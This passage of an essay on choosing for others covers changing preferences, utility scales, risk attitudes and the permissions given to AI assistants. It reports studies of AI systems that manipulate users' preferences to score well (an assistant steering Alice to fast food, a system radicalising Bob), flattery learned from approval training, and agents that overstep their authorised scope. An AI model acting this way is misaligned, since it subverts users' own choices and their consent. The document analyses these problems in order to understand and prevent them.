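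The directive is most useful early in an episode, before she has done much harm, but that is also when it is hardest to justify. If she can still understand her situation and weigh the options, her refusal looks like a competent change of mind, and forcing treatment on her would give her less authority over her own life than the nobleman has over his. If doctors wait until she has clearly lost capacity, they may be able to treat her under ordinary mental health law anyway, so the directive adds less. Families or clinicians may also press patients into signing, or mistake an ordinary burst of energy for the start of mania.

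These objections apply more to broad directives than to narrow ones. If the woman lists particular warning signs, can revoke the document whenever she is well, and requires an independent doctor to confirm that her judgement is impaired, her earlier instruction will override very few competent decisions. A doctor who finds her competent should let her refuse, even if she will probably regret it. The nobleman's wife could not use such a directive, because she has no illness to cite.

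### Adding up the selves

All these disputes are about whether a person's past, present or future preferences should take priority. One could instead ask which preferences the person would prefer to have, as the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit proposed for decisions that change what people want. But as Strohmaier and Messerli explain, preferences about preferences can also change, so one would still have to decide whether the past, present or future ones should take priority.

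Pettigrew would let every self count. He treats a person as something like a committee whose members hold different values, and proposes that they choose by a weighted average:

U(o) = Σ_i α_i × U_i(o)

Here U_i(o) is the utility of outcome o to the self at time i, α_i is that self's weight, and the weights add up to 1. The person then maximises the expected value of this average, using only their present beliefs about the world. Earlier beliefs don't need a separate weight, because a reasonable person has already taken account of what they learned in the past. Earlier values do need one, just as a committee member has grounds to complain if the chair acts only on the chair's own values, but not if the chair relies on the best available evidence.

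Suppose selling the painting is worth +10 to Mara as she was, −15 to her as she is and +10 to her as she will be. With weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the sale is worth

0.1 × 10 − 0.6 × 15 + 0.3 × 10 = −5

and the agent should keep the painting. If the present Mara's weight is a, the sale is worth 10 − 25a, so the agent should sell if a is below 0.4. Future preferences can also be uncertain. If the future Mara is equally likely to value the sale at +10 or at +50, perhaps because she may be short of money, her average is 30 and the sale is worth 1 − 9 + 9 = +1. A self who may never exist can therefore settle the matter.

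The main objection is that almost everything depends on the weights, and rationality does not fix them. Susanne Burri makes it in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022) by developing one of Pettigrew's cases. Fernando can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to charity, but knows that when he retires he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks it reasonable to give more weight to selves whose values and memories are closer to our present ones, which favours the charity. Burri invents Fernanda, who wants portraits now and will prefer charity later. By the same reasoning, she should bind herself to the portraits, although one might think that her later, more generous values deserve more weight. Pettigrew's theory allows further reasons for choosing weights, so it can accommodate either answer, but it then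 gives Fernanda little guidance. Burri still recommends the book, because she doubts that any decision theory could do much better.

This objection is more serious when an agent is choosing for someone else. If the agent sets the weights, whether Mara keeps her painting depends on the agent's view of which Mara matters most. If it asks Mara to set them, her present self again decides, and could give itself a weight of 1.

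The result can also depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. Pettigrew imagines deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. If the outcome of adopting is described simply as "becoming her parent", it is worth 2 to each of his present and later selves, while not adopting is worth 1. But his later selves care strongly whether Sophie is an introvert or an extrovert. When he separates those futures and gives his selves equal weight, adoption is worth 0, so he should not adopt. The two answers differ because each self calculated its value of 2 using its own beliefs, whereas the detailed calculation uses his present beliefs throughout. Pettigrew proposes describing outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of his selves will ever care about. Few people could do this for themselves, and it would be even harder for an agent.

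### When the agent changes what the principal wants

Mara's future preferences also raise a problem that her past ones do not, because the agent can influence who she becomes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant has been trained to maximise her future satisfaction. It learns that soothing her health worries satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, so it helps her become someone who happily lives on fast food.

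Carroll and colleagues represent such situations with a model in which preferences can change at every step. It has five elements:

- a set of states of the world, s
- a set of states of mind, θ, covering whatever affects the person's evaluations, including beliefs and emotions
- a set of actions, a, that the AI system can take
- a rule giving the probability of each next state of the world and of mind, given the present ones and the action
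- a reward function R_θ for each state of mind, which gives the value of each step to someone in that state

The standard model has only one reward function, so it is clear what the system should maximise. When a person's preferences change, the same step can be good according to one state of mind and bad according to another, and the designer has to choose which state of mind to judge it by.

In their main example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure makes him a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his natural state of mind if the system stops. In that natural state, he rates each exposure at −100, but as a conspiracy theorist he rates it at +100. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 and the system acts three times. If we score each step by Bob's preferences when it begins, exposing him every time scores −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, so the system should convert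 him. By his original preferences, the three exposures score −300. By his final preferences, they score +300, and even a single exposure would score higher than doing nothing.

Carroll and colleagues judge whether a system has influenced someone by comparing how the person's states of mind develop with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. They then compare eight notions of alignment that differ in whose evaluation counts.

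| Notion | Whose evaluation counts | What it does about influence |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to satisfy later |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Gives the system a free hand to change the person |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Tends to lock in the starting preferences, and can still change them |
| Natural shifts reward | That of the person as they would have developed without the system | Allows for natural change, but can still reward influence |
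| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Forbids all influence, which often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the present step only | Prevents slow manipulation but not quick tricks such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | That of one state of mind chosen as correct | Depends on someone's choice, and can still lead the person away from that state |
| ParetoUD | Every state of mind the person could reach | Allows only what none of them ranks below inaction, which is often nothing else |

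Serving someone's initial preferences can change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that acts on his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes.

The last notion, ParetoUD, is the most cautious about harm. A policy must be at least as good as inaction according to every reachable set of preferences, and no other policy that meets this condition may improve on it. In Bob's case only inaction passes, because the conspiracy theorist and the natural Bob disagree about everything else. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight notions either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their small, invented examples show that each notion can fail, but not how often real systems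 would fail in these ways.

Which preferences count matters for Mara because a maximiser can gain more by changing her preferences than by learning them. In case B, asking her has an expected utility of 4. If the agent could first make her want to sell, perhaps by sending her gloomy articles about the painter for a month, it could count on the full gain of 10. She would then give permission when asked, so an agent that always asks and always obeys can still determine the outcome if it has enough control over the answer.

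### Approval after the fact

People often justify a decision made for someone else by saying that the person will be grateful later. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use a version of this idea to judge nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options. On their test, a nudge is legitimate if the people it affects would judge themselves better off afterwards, given time to reflect, full information and no errors of reasoning. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses an objection by L. A. Paul and Sunstein. Suppose the government nudges a man who prefers to remain childless into adopting a child. He comes to love the child and is glad he adopted. The nudge passes the test, but only because it produced the values he now uses to judge it.

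The idealised conditions do not help, because the new father really does prefer his new life and is making no mistake. Ratification in law has the same flaw if an agent can sell without authority and then persuade its principal to approve the sale. The flaw may also affect the training of language models, in which people compare finished answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Carroll and colleagues liken this training to final reward, and suggest that it may help explain why models flatter people or hide information from them.

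One could require approval both before and after the act. This would rule out the nudge towards adoption, since the man would have objected beforehand. Pettigrew considers this change and argues that it isn't enough. It also wouldn't stop an agent that had begun influencing the principal before the principal was first asked, as with the gloomy articles, and it would rule out help that people resist at first and later have good reason to value.

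Later approval still has some value as evidence when the agent's act did not create it. When a woman with bipolar disorder is grateful for treatment after an episode, she has returned to the outlook she had when she wrote her directive, so her gratitude matches a judgement she made before the doctors intervened. If Mara is glad of a sale because she has learned that the painter's work was forged, her approval rests on a fact anyone can check. If she is glad only because her agent spent a month persuading her that the picture was ugly, her approval is evidence of little except that the persuasion worked.

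An agent cannot realistically avoid all influence on a person's preferences. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, draw on research suggesting that people partly construct their preferences while answering questions about them. In one experiment, more people favoured a medical treatment when they heard its survival rate than when they heard the equivalent death rate. Mara may likewise give one answer if her agent asks whether she would like to accept an excellent offer, and another if it asks whether she is ready to part with her picture. Asking her is still better than guessing, but she may not have had a settled wish before the agent asked.

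Kanwal and Tran therefore propose that designers should govern how AI systems influence preferences over time, instead of only trying to satisfy the preferences people have now. They divide preferences into layers, from passing wants through practical goals and commitments to lasting values, all of which can change. They consider influence acceptable if the person's values develop coherently and on sound evidence, the person endorses this development on reflection, and the system avoids manipulation and leaves the person more able to act under uncertainty.

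These conditions would rule out showing Mara the gloomy articles, which give her a one-sided picture of the evidence. They would allow an agent to tell her that she will soon move to a smaller flat and may have no room for the painting, even if that changes her mind. But reflective endorsement is a form of approval, and a sufficiently persuasive agent could produce that too. Her endorsement would be a useful safeguard only if she gave it after hearing from people other than her agent, or after spending some time away from it.

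## Comparing the principal's possible preferences and setting the level of risk

In case A, Mara's agent multiplied a gain of 10 by 0.8, subtracted 0.2 times a loss of 15, and concluded that selling the painting was worth +5. The 10 is Mara's gain from the sale if she wants to sell, and the 15 is her loss if she doesn't. Combining them makes sense only if both are measured in the same unit, and we can't establish that from Mara's choices.

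Suppose she wants to keep the painting. By watching what she gives up to keep it and which gambles she accepts, the agent might learn that she would mind losing it three times as much as losing a favourite vase. If she wanted to sell, similar observations would show how the sale compared with other things she wanted in that state. But she is never in both states at once, so no choice of hers compares one with the other. If u represents her preferences in one state, so does

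v(o) = k × u(o) + c

for any positive k and any c, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure temperature. An expected-utility maximiser can ignore the origin, c, because it adds the same amount to selling and to keeping. The unit, k, does matter. If we triple the unit for the Mara who wants to keep the painting, the loss becomes 45 and selling is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 45 = −1

The agent should now keep the painting, although nothing Mara would do in either state has changed.

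The same problem arises when we compare different people's preferences. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives the example of Alice, who prefers coffee to tea, and Bob, who prefers beer to vodka. Given only their utility functions, it is meaningless to say that her preference is twice as strong as his.

However, a rough comparison is often enough. In case A the agent should sell unless an unwanted sale is more than four times as bad as a wanted sale is good. In case B it should keep the painting unless the loss from an unwanted sale is less than two-thirds of the gain from a wanted one. An agent that can rule out these extremes doesn't need an exact scale.

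### Finding a common scale

One remedy is to rescale Mara's possible utility functions so that they share a statistic, such as the range from the worst option to the best, or the variance, which is how widely the values spread around their average. *Statistical normalization methods* favours equal variance, mainly for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. The aim is to give equally probable theories an "equal say" in the decision.

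If the agent equalises the functions over tonight's two options alone, the gain and the loss become equal under either method. The threshold for selling is then 0.5, and the agent is back to following Mara's likeliest wish. This can also lead it in circles. Suppose it could lend the painting to a museum as well, and three rankings are equally likely:

- sell, lend, keep
- lend, keep, sell
- keep, sell, lend

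Taking two options at a time, the agent would choose selling over lending, lending over keeping, and keeping over selling.

Equalising over all the options Mara might ever face avoids the circle. Suppose there are ten equally likely options, including selling the painting and keeping it. If Mara wants to keep it, she would mind only selling and likes the other nine options equally. If she wants to sell, she likes five options equally, including selling, and is less keen on the other five, including keeping, to an equal degree. Selling and keeping are at opposite ends of the range in both cases, so equal ranges still give a threshold of 0.5. Equal variances give more weight to her wish to keep the painting, because that wish sets only one option apart from the rest. The gap between selling and keeping is then 3.33 standard deviations if she wants to keep and 2 if she wants to sell, so the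 threshold is 3.33/5.33, or about 0.63.

But the result depends on which options are on the list. If the agent adds ten more, all of which the first Mara likes and half of which the second likes, the threshold rises to about 0.70. *Statistical normalization methods* suggests weighting each option by how probable the person deciding thought it was before seeing any evidence, but acknowledges that this is hard to do in practice. Giving each possible Mara an equal say is also a strange aim here, because only one Mara exists, and the agent wrongs nobody by giving less weight to a possible Mara who would barely care. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post by a collaborator on the normalisation research, says the search for a principled method has "in a certain sense" failed.

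The agent could instead compare the two Maras as we compare two friends. We often judge which of two people wants something more by how they talk about it, how long they think about it and what they would give up for it. The comparison should be easier for two states of one person, who probably shows disappointment in much the same way in both. But there is no agreed theory of how such judgements work, and an agent that loves paintings may overestimate how much Mara would miss hers.

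Comparing the preferences in money can mislead, because a pound may matter more to Mara in one case than in the other. Suppose she would pay £1,500 to prevent an unwanted sale and £1,000 to secure a wanted one. The loss then looks one and a half times as large as the gain. But if she wants to sell because she is short of money, each pound matters more to her in that case, and the comparison understates the gain. The choice of scale can also decide a dispute between moral theories. Average utilitarianism ranks worlds by average wellbeing and total utilitarianism by the sum. If we set the stakes equal for both theories in a world of one person, total utilitarianism will dominate nearly every decision involving billions of people, but if we set them equal at an unimaginably large population, average utilitarianism will dominate those decisions.

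Finally, the agent could use Mara's own view of the stakes by asking her, before any offer arrives, how bad an unwanted sale would be compared with missing a sale she wanted. This seems the best of the remedies, because the scale is then hers. But she would answer from her present state and may not take seriously how she would feel in another. The agent also has to ask in advance, because if it could reach her tonight, it could ask whether to sell.

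### When the principal has no preference

So far we have assumed that Mara either wants to sell the painting or wants to keep it, and that the agent doesn't know which. But she may be torn. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield describe someone with no preference between bowling and a picnic, who then learns that the tram to the picnic costs ten cents more. If the two outings had been exactly equal in value, the extra ten cents would make bowling the better choice, but many people would remain undecided. Assigning a single number to each outing cannot represent this attitude, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

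Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, calls such an attitude insensitive to mild sweetening and builds a puzzle on it. Suppose you have no preference between a seascape and a portrait, and would still have none if a dollar were added to either. Someone tosses a coin to decide which picture goes in the left-hand of two closed boxes and which in the right-hand one. You then see a dollar go into the right-hand box.

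| | Seascape in the right box | Portrait in the right box |
|---|---|---|
| Take the right box | Seascape and a dollar | Portrait and a dollar |
| Take the left box | Portrait | Seascape |

You may clearly take the right box. The puzzle is whether you must.

Hare gives two arguments that you must take the right box. The first is that you know of a reason to take it, the dollar, and of no reason to take the left. The second is that each box offers an equal chance of either picture, and the right box adds a dollar. If there were only one box, and you could take it with or without a dollar, you would have to take the dollar, and the chances there are exactly the same. Hare leans towards a theory he calls prospectism, on which an act is permissible only if it maximises expected utility under at least one consistent way of filling the gaps in your preferences. However you fill them, the right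 box has the higher expected utility, by the value of a dollar.

On the other hand, you know that if you looked inside the boxes, you would have no preference between them, whichever picture each one held. It seems odd that you must take the right box when you already know that, with more information, you would see nothing wrong with taking the left. Bales and colleagues defend the view that you may take the left box with a principle they call Competitiveness, under which you may choose an act if, however the world turns out, its result is no worse than that of any alternative.

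They also attack the argument about reasons. Suppose a fire has destroyed your belongings, and a charity tosses a coin to decide which of two boxes gets a voucher for a suit shop and which gets one for a casual clothes shop. The right box also gets a dollar, and if the coin lands heads, each box gets a suit. You should plainly take the left box, because you would most like the casual voucher together with a suit, and only the left box can contain both. But if you count item by item, the boxes offer the same chances of each voucher and of a suit, so the dollar seems to be a reason to take the right. Reasons therefore attach to whole outcomes, and we cannot always count them piece by piece. This is a good objection to counting reasons in general, but it relies on a suit being worth more with one voucher than with the other, whereas in Hare's case the dollar is worth the same with either picture.

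Bales and colleagues object to prospectism by replacing the coin with a die, so that the seascape goes in the right box only on a six. Prospectism then permits either box again, because on some ways of filling the gaps in the preferences, the seascape is worth far more than the portrait. It is strange for a duty to take the dollar to vanish when the chances become uneven. Perhaps no theory avoids every awkward result. *Hard Choices Made Harder* argues that a handful of plausible constraints on choice with incomplete preferences cannot all be true.

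The case for the right box is stronger when an agent chooses for someone else. If the agent takes the left box for Mara, it has no answer when she asks why it left a dollar behind, even though she cannot say that she would have preferred the contents of the other box. If the agent faced this choice for her a hundred times, she would end up with about fifty seascapes and fifty portraits whichever box it took, but taking the right box each time would also bring her $100.

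Comparing Mara's possible preferences in dollars doesn't help if she is torn between selling and keeping her painting. In that case she has no hidden wish for the agent to discover, so the best reason to ask her is the one consent theorists give, which is that the choice is hers to make.

### Taking risks for someone else

Even with a shared scale and complete preferences, the agent has to decide how cautious to be. Suppose you value every year of life equally and must choose between a treatment that is certain to shorten your life by two years and one with a 10 per cent chance of shortening it by 18. The second treatment shortens your life by 1.8 years on average, so you would maximize expected utility by choosing it, at least if utility measures how much you value each outcome. Many people would choose the certain loss, and a growing number of decision theorists think this can be rational.

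Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility allows for such caution. For an act with two possible outcomes, it starts with the worse one and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of its probability:

REU = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. For a cautious person, r(p) is below p, so the better outcome gets less weight. In case A, the worse outcome is −15 and the possible improvement is 25.

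| Weighting | r(0.8) | Score for selling | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.8 | −15 + 20 = +5 | Sell |
| p² | 0.64 | −15 + 16 = +1 | Sell |
| p³ | 0.512 | −15 + 12.8 = −2.2 | Keep |

Weighting by p² can be read as scoring an act by the average outcome of the worse of two independent attempts, and weighting by p³ as using the worst of three. The probability needed to justify selling rises from 0.6 to about 0.77 with p² and 0.84 with p³.

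If the principal's attitude to risk is known, perhaps the agent should adopt it. *What to do when a transformative experience might change your attitudes to risk* (2023) describes a case in which other people choose your medical treatment after asking your friends and family how you feel about risk. The first treatment offers a one-quarter chance of an outcome worth 10 and otherwise 7. The second offers a three-quarters chance of 10 and otherwise 2. If you are neutral about risk, they should choose the second, because its expected utility is 8 and the first's is 7.75. If you are risk-averse, with a risk function of p², they should choose the first, which scores about 7.2 against 6.5 for the second.

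The philosopher Johanna Thoma argues in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) that whether an agent owes the principal this deference depends partly on what an attitude to risk is. Buchak sees it as a way of pursuing one's goals. If so, an agent that gambles for a cautious principal and wins has given her everything she wanted. Other theorists think people value safety for its own sake, in which case the agent has deprived her of something even if the gamble succeeds. The argument for deference is much clearer on the second view. On the first, a cautious person might even prefer a bolder agent. Ordinary practice offers little guidance, since a meta-analysis by Polman and Wu found that what people choose for others is relatively unrelated to what they predict those others would choose.

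When the principal's attitude to risk is unknown, Buchak thinks the agent should adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. She argues that a reasonable person could blame the agent for being too bold, but not for being too careful within those limits. Thoma replies that Buchak does not justify this asymmetry, since a bold principal may have good reason to complain about missed opportunities. Thoma also reports an argument by Hecht that a long shot can be permissible if it is someone's chance of reaching a minimally decent life.

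Buchak's proposal also requires a fuller comparison between Mara's possible preferences than expected utility does. To find the worst outcome, the agent has to rank outcomes across both states, so it needs to know how the zero points of the two scales compare. Suppose that loving the painting makes Mara's life 20 better whether or not she keeps it. If she loves it, keeping it is then worth 20 and losing it 5, while the figures for a Mara who wants to sell are unchanged. Selling still beats keeping by 5 in expected utility. But with p³, selling scores 5 + 0.512 × 5 = 7.56 and keeping scores 0.008 × 20 = 0.16. The cautious agent, who kept the painting before, should now sell it, because the worst outcome is leaving Mara with a painting she doesn't want. An instruction to be careful therefore gives the agent little guidance until it knows which mistake would leave her worse off.

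### One user or all of them

When an AI system makes the choice, it may also be unclear whose attitude to risk should count. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) calls this the moral proxy problem. The system could act for the individual user, or for the designers and regulators who determine how thousands of copies behave.

In Thoma's main example, an automated rescue centre can send a team to one of two accidents. The team will certainly save one person at the first, while at the second it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Thoma thinks a human coordinator could reasonably choose the first, although the second saves 1.5 people on average. But a designer who settles a hundred such choices at once is comparing 100 people saved for certain with an average of 150, and the chance of saving fewer than 100 is under half a per cent. For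 the designer, always choosing the certain rescue looks unreasonably cautious. Thoma adds elsewhere that in many such areas, when individual people made the decisions, nobody faced the combined choice.

Thoma argues that if each system is as cautious as its user, the combined results will almost certainly be worse. But if designers make every system neutral about risk, they impose one attitude on people who reasonably disagree, and users may feel responsible for gambles they would have refused. Standard design methods already reflect the designer's preference for risk neutrality, because they train a system to maximise the expected value of its goals. She suggests that users could set the level of risk themselves.

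If an AI assistant has 100 users, all in Mara's position in case A, and sells every painting, the expected total is +500. The total will be negative only if fewer than 60 of the users wanted to sell, which is extremely unlikely if their wishes are independent and the estimate of 0.8 is right. So the designer has a strong reason to let the assistant sell, even if every user would weight by p³. But about 20 users will lose paintings they wanted to keep, while the others benefit. When the agent gambled for Mara alone, she stood to receive both the gains and the losses. With many users, the assistant imposes losses on some so that others can gain, and utilitarianism is often criticized for allowing this.

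A rescue service acts for the public, so it can more easily justify maximising the number of people it saves. An agent acting for Mara can't justify risking her property on the grounds that such bets are profitable across its other clients. But it has a reason to take more risk when it makes many choices for her. With p³, each of a hundred independent sales like the one in case A would score −2.2 on its own, but the whole series would score about +415, because her gains would almost certainly outweigh her losses. A cautious principal who thought about the whole series could therefore want her agent to take small risks that she would refuse one at a time. Zhou (2026), in a Princeton thesis on therapeutic AI, similarly argues that when patients' attitudes to risk are unknown, the right approach depends on how many people a decision affects and how often it recurs.

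These combined results assume that the assistant's errors about different users are independent. If the assistant misreads every user in the same way, and the true chance that each wants to sell is 0.55, each sale loses 1.25 on average. Selling more paintings then makes an overall loss more likely.

### What an answer settles

If Mara answers the phone and judges correctly, the agent doesn't need to compare her possible selves to make the decision. Letting her decide is worth 8 whether an unwanted sale would be worth −15 or −45, because she will prevent it. She also applies her own attitude to risk, and she can choose even if she has no settled preference. An agent that doubts its scale therefore has an extra reason to ask. It still needs some comparison to judge whether the matter is important enough to interrupt her.

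She can also settle much of this in advance by telling the agent to sell only when 90 per cent sure that she wants the sale. The agent can follow this instruction without knowing her reason for it. She may think an unwanted sale is nine times as bad as a wanted one is good. Or she may think it is only one and a half times as bad but be very cautious, giving a probability p that the sale is wanted a weight close to p⁵.

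If Mara has said nothing and nobody can reach her, the consent standard still forbids the sale in case A, whatever the scale, so a consent theorist doesn't need to compare the gain with the loss.

Consent is less helpful when the agent has permission to act but no duty either way. In case B, if Mara's old instruction permits the sale without requiring it, the agent may sell or keep the painting. To choose well, it has to compare how bad it would be to sell the painting when she wants to keep it with how bad it would be to keep it when she wants to sell. The same is true if she told the agent to buy and sell as it thinks best. For an unconscious patient who left no instructions, even doing nothing may be fatal. Someone else has to judge whether unwanted treatment would be worse for this patient than an unwanted death, and how much risk of either to accept, although the patient is the one entitled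 to decide.

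## AI assistants acting for users

An AI assistant that books travel, answers email and orders groceries has to decide many times a day whether to act on what its user probably wants or ask first. Its developer settles much of this in advance through written rules and training. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish their rules, which combine predicting what the user wants with getting the user's permission, much as agency law does.

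### What developers tell their assistants

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions in a "chain of command". Rules that nobody may override come first, followed by OpenAI's other rules, instructions from developers who build products on its models, instructions from users, and finally default guidelines. The guidelines leave the most room for predicting what the user wants, because the assistant may set them aside based on context or the user's history, without an explicit instruction. *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that OpenAI expects a model carrying out a task to fill in missing details itself, while carefully controlling its effects on the world.

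In OpenAI's example of a wrong prediction, a user says "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files. The assistant should notice which actions depend on its assumptions about the user's intent, ask questions where appropriate, and be especially careful with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email. For longer autonomous work, OpenAI requires the assistant and user to share a scope that sets what the assistant may pursue and when it must pause for approval. The scope must also include a time or event after which the assistant stops unless the user renews the scope. Under this rule, Mara's three-year-old instruction to sell would probably have expired.

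A later instruction replaces an earlier one of the same rank, so users can change their minds at any time, as principals can under agency law. But OpenAI also tells the assistant to disregard an instruction that it suspects is mistaken, so prediction can affect whether it follows even an explicit instruction. If Mara refused to sell her painting because she wrongly believed a museum would exhibit it, this rule might seem to support overruling her, although the rule about irreversible acts is a reason to check with her first.

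Askell and Carlsmith set out the equivalent rules for Anthropic's assistant, Claude, in *Claude's constitution*. They ask Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to attend to the user's underlying goals and unstated standards. This requires Claude to predict what the user wants, but it should stay within what its principals have asked and authorised it to do, and respect their right to make decisions that are theirs to make.

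Askell and Carlsmith reason about when to ask much as an expected-utility maximiser would. Waiting for a reply can waste a lot of time on a long task, so Claude should look for ways to keep working, for example by making easily reversible choices. A pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a potentially destructive act. Claude should also avoid high-stakes autonomous acts that its principals have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. Predicting that the user would refuse is therefore enough reason for Claude not to act, just as a human agent loses authority when they should realise that the principal would no longer assent.

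Both companies rely on prediction mainly to decide how an assistant should carry out a task, and on permission to decide what the task may include. The boundary is not always clear. For example, an assistant with permission to book a trip must decide whether travel insurance is a detail of the trip or a separate purchase.

Published rules are also weak evidence of how assistants behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

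### One request, many actions

Mara's agent had to make only one decision, about a painting, but an AI assistant may turn a single request into dozens of actions that the user never sees. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes the concerns of thirty experts who discussed the consequences at a three-day workshop in Valencia in March 2026. It reports their opinions and does not measure how often each problem occurs.

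In one example, a user asks an assistant to reserve a table at a restaurant. The assistant gives the user's address to a booking service, the booking fails, and it tries another restaurant. The first service still has the address, although the user might have preferred to deal only with the second. The user consented to a reservation, and giving an address may well be incidental to making one, but nobody asked whether the user would accept giving it to every service the assistant might try.

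Withdrawing consent is also harder, because if the user cancels halfway through, another AI system that received part of the task may carry on. Agency law excuses an agent who has not yet heard of a revocation, such as the one who bought the piano while the letter revoking the authority to buy it was still in the post. If that excuse applied separately to every system in a chain, a user could cancel a task and still find most of it done. The company that splits up the task is better placed than the user to make sure a cancellation reaches every system working on it.

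Stored preferences cause the same problem more slowly. An assistant may keep a note that its user prefers aisle seats, without recording when the user said so or whether they said it at all. It needs the date to estimate how likely the preference is to have changed, and the source to tell a permission from a passing remark or its own earlier guess. Tang and colleagues' two records, one for predictions and one for verified permissions, would keep permissions separate from remarks and guesses, but the assistant would still need a date for each prediction.

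Developers may also be rewarding assistants for going ahead without checking. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that training and testing produce "compliance bias", an incentive to proceed without the necessary information or authority. In many tests, an assistant that guesses a missing detail correctly scores as well as one that checked. They cite Kapoor and colleagues, who observed that graders for some web tasks give a zero both to an assistant that declines to act and to one that leaks the user's credit card details.

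Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want assistants to pause in three situations. If a user says "give Sarah a bonus" without saying which Sarah or how much, the assistant should ask. If it can't tell whether its last step worked, it should run one check. If the next step would commit the user to something they have not clearly approved, it should explain the consequences and ask for approval. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and models from seven families, software that enforced these pauses blocked 87.5 to 91 per cent of hazardous actions. It also obstructed some legitimate work, remaining usable in 75 to 92 per cent of the scenarios where the assistant had authority.

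In the first situation the assistant should ask for information, and in the third it should ask for permission, even when it is already sure of the answer. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell these apart. It presents a user's instruction and a proposed action, and the model must choose between acting, asking for authorisation, requesting information and refusing. The directions warn the model against requesting information merely to get permission. An assistant that treats all its questions as requests for information could conclude that it has permission to act as soon as it knows everything it needs.

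### When users stop reading

Jenkins and colleagues expect that asking users before every action will fail to secure their consent, because people learn to click without reading, which is why cookie banners on websites have failed.

A user who approves everything gives the assistant no information. If Mara said yes to every request in case A, letting her decide would be worth 5, the same as selling without asking, and asking would also interrupt her. Automatic approval is a problem for the consent standard too. On Bolinger's view, a reflexive click can count as consent, because the user knows what clicking communicates and could have done otherwise. The assistant would then have permission for everything, and the user would lose the protection that asking was supposed to provide.

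An assistant could instead learn how often each user likes to be asked. In *PrefIx*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with users simulated by a language model, each with a hidden preference about matters such as how often the assistant should ask for confirmation. Assistants that considered these preferences scored 7.6 per cent higher for user experience on average, with gains ranging from 3.6 to 11.6 per cent across four models. Other language models gave the scores, which agreed only moderately to fairly well with human ratings.

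Adapting this way could reduce fatigue, but someone who wants fewer questions has not necessarily permitted more actions. They might want the assistant to do less, or to save its questions for the evening. An assistant that infers wider permission from a user's impatience is again relying on a prediction of what the user would allow.

Users can also set the limits themselves. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a study of user-written rules in which participants chose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for each of eight things an assistant might do unasked, including buying an optional extra for a trip, deleting an old record and reading their private messages. Their choices are actual consent given in advance, like Mara telling her agent to buy and sell as it thinks best. Such choices work best for kinds of action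 that people can foresee, but even a foreseeable kind can be broad, as "buying an optional extra" covers both a £3 seat reservation and a £300 upgrade.

### A permission system that learns from answers

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, which is designed to ask users fewer questions without letting the assistant guess what it may do. Many assistants reach email, files and other tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Users typically see a prompt offering "Allow Once" or "Always Allow" for a whole tool. Someone who chooses "Always Allow" for file search so the assistant can find a price list has also allowed it to search for their bank statements.

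ConLeash sits between the assistant and its tools, and handles each request in four steps:

1. It describes the request by where the data comes from, where the data will go, how sensitive it is, and what the action will do, such as reading or deleting.
2. It checks the request against any fixed rules the user has made, such as never sending files from outside the project folder to outsiders. If the request breaks one, ConLeash blocks it.
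3. Otherwise, it checks whether the request falls within something the user has already allowed. If so, the request goes through without a prompt.
4. If not, it asks the user and offers permissions of different breadths. The user's choice becomes a rule for later requests.

A request φ falls within an earlier permission φ′, written φ ⊑ φ′, if it goes no further than φ′ on any of the four counts. If the user lets the assistant search the sales folder for prices, ConLeash allows further searches of that folder but prompts the user again if the assistant tries to search the user's whole home directory. If the user agrees to the wider search, the fixed rule still stops the assistant from emailing a private file to an outsider, even if it compresses the file first.

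ConLeash learns from the user's answers in a way that a consent theorist can accept, because it extends permission only as far as the option the user picked. An expected-utility maximiser would instead take the user's approval of one search as evidence about what else they would approve.

Li and colleagues tested it on 984 recorded sequences of tool use. It let through 98.3 per cent of harmless requests without asking the user, and caught 99.4 per cent of those that went beyond what the user had allowed. In 50 real sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such requests. In a trial with 16 people, 15 preferred it to the alternatives and one had no preference. Participants granted lasting permissions with limits 3.5 times as often as they granted unlimited ones under the usual prompts. The trial was too small and too short to show whether users would still read the options after six months.

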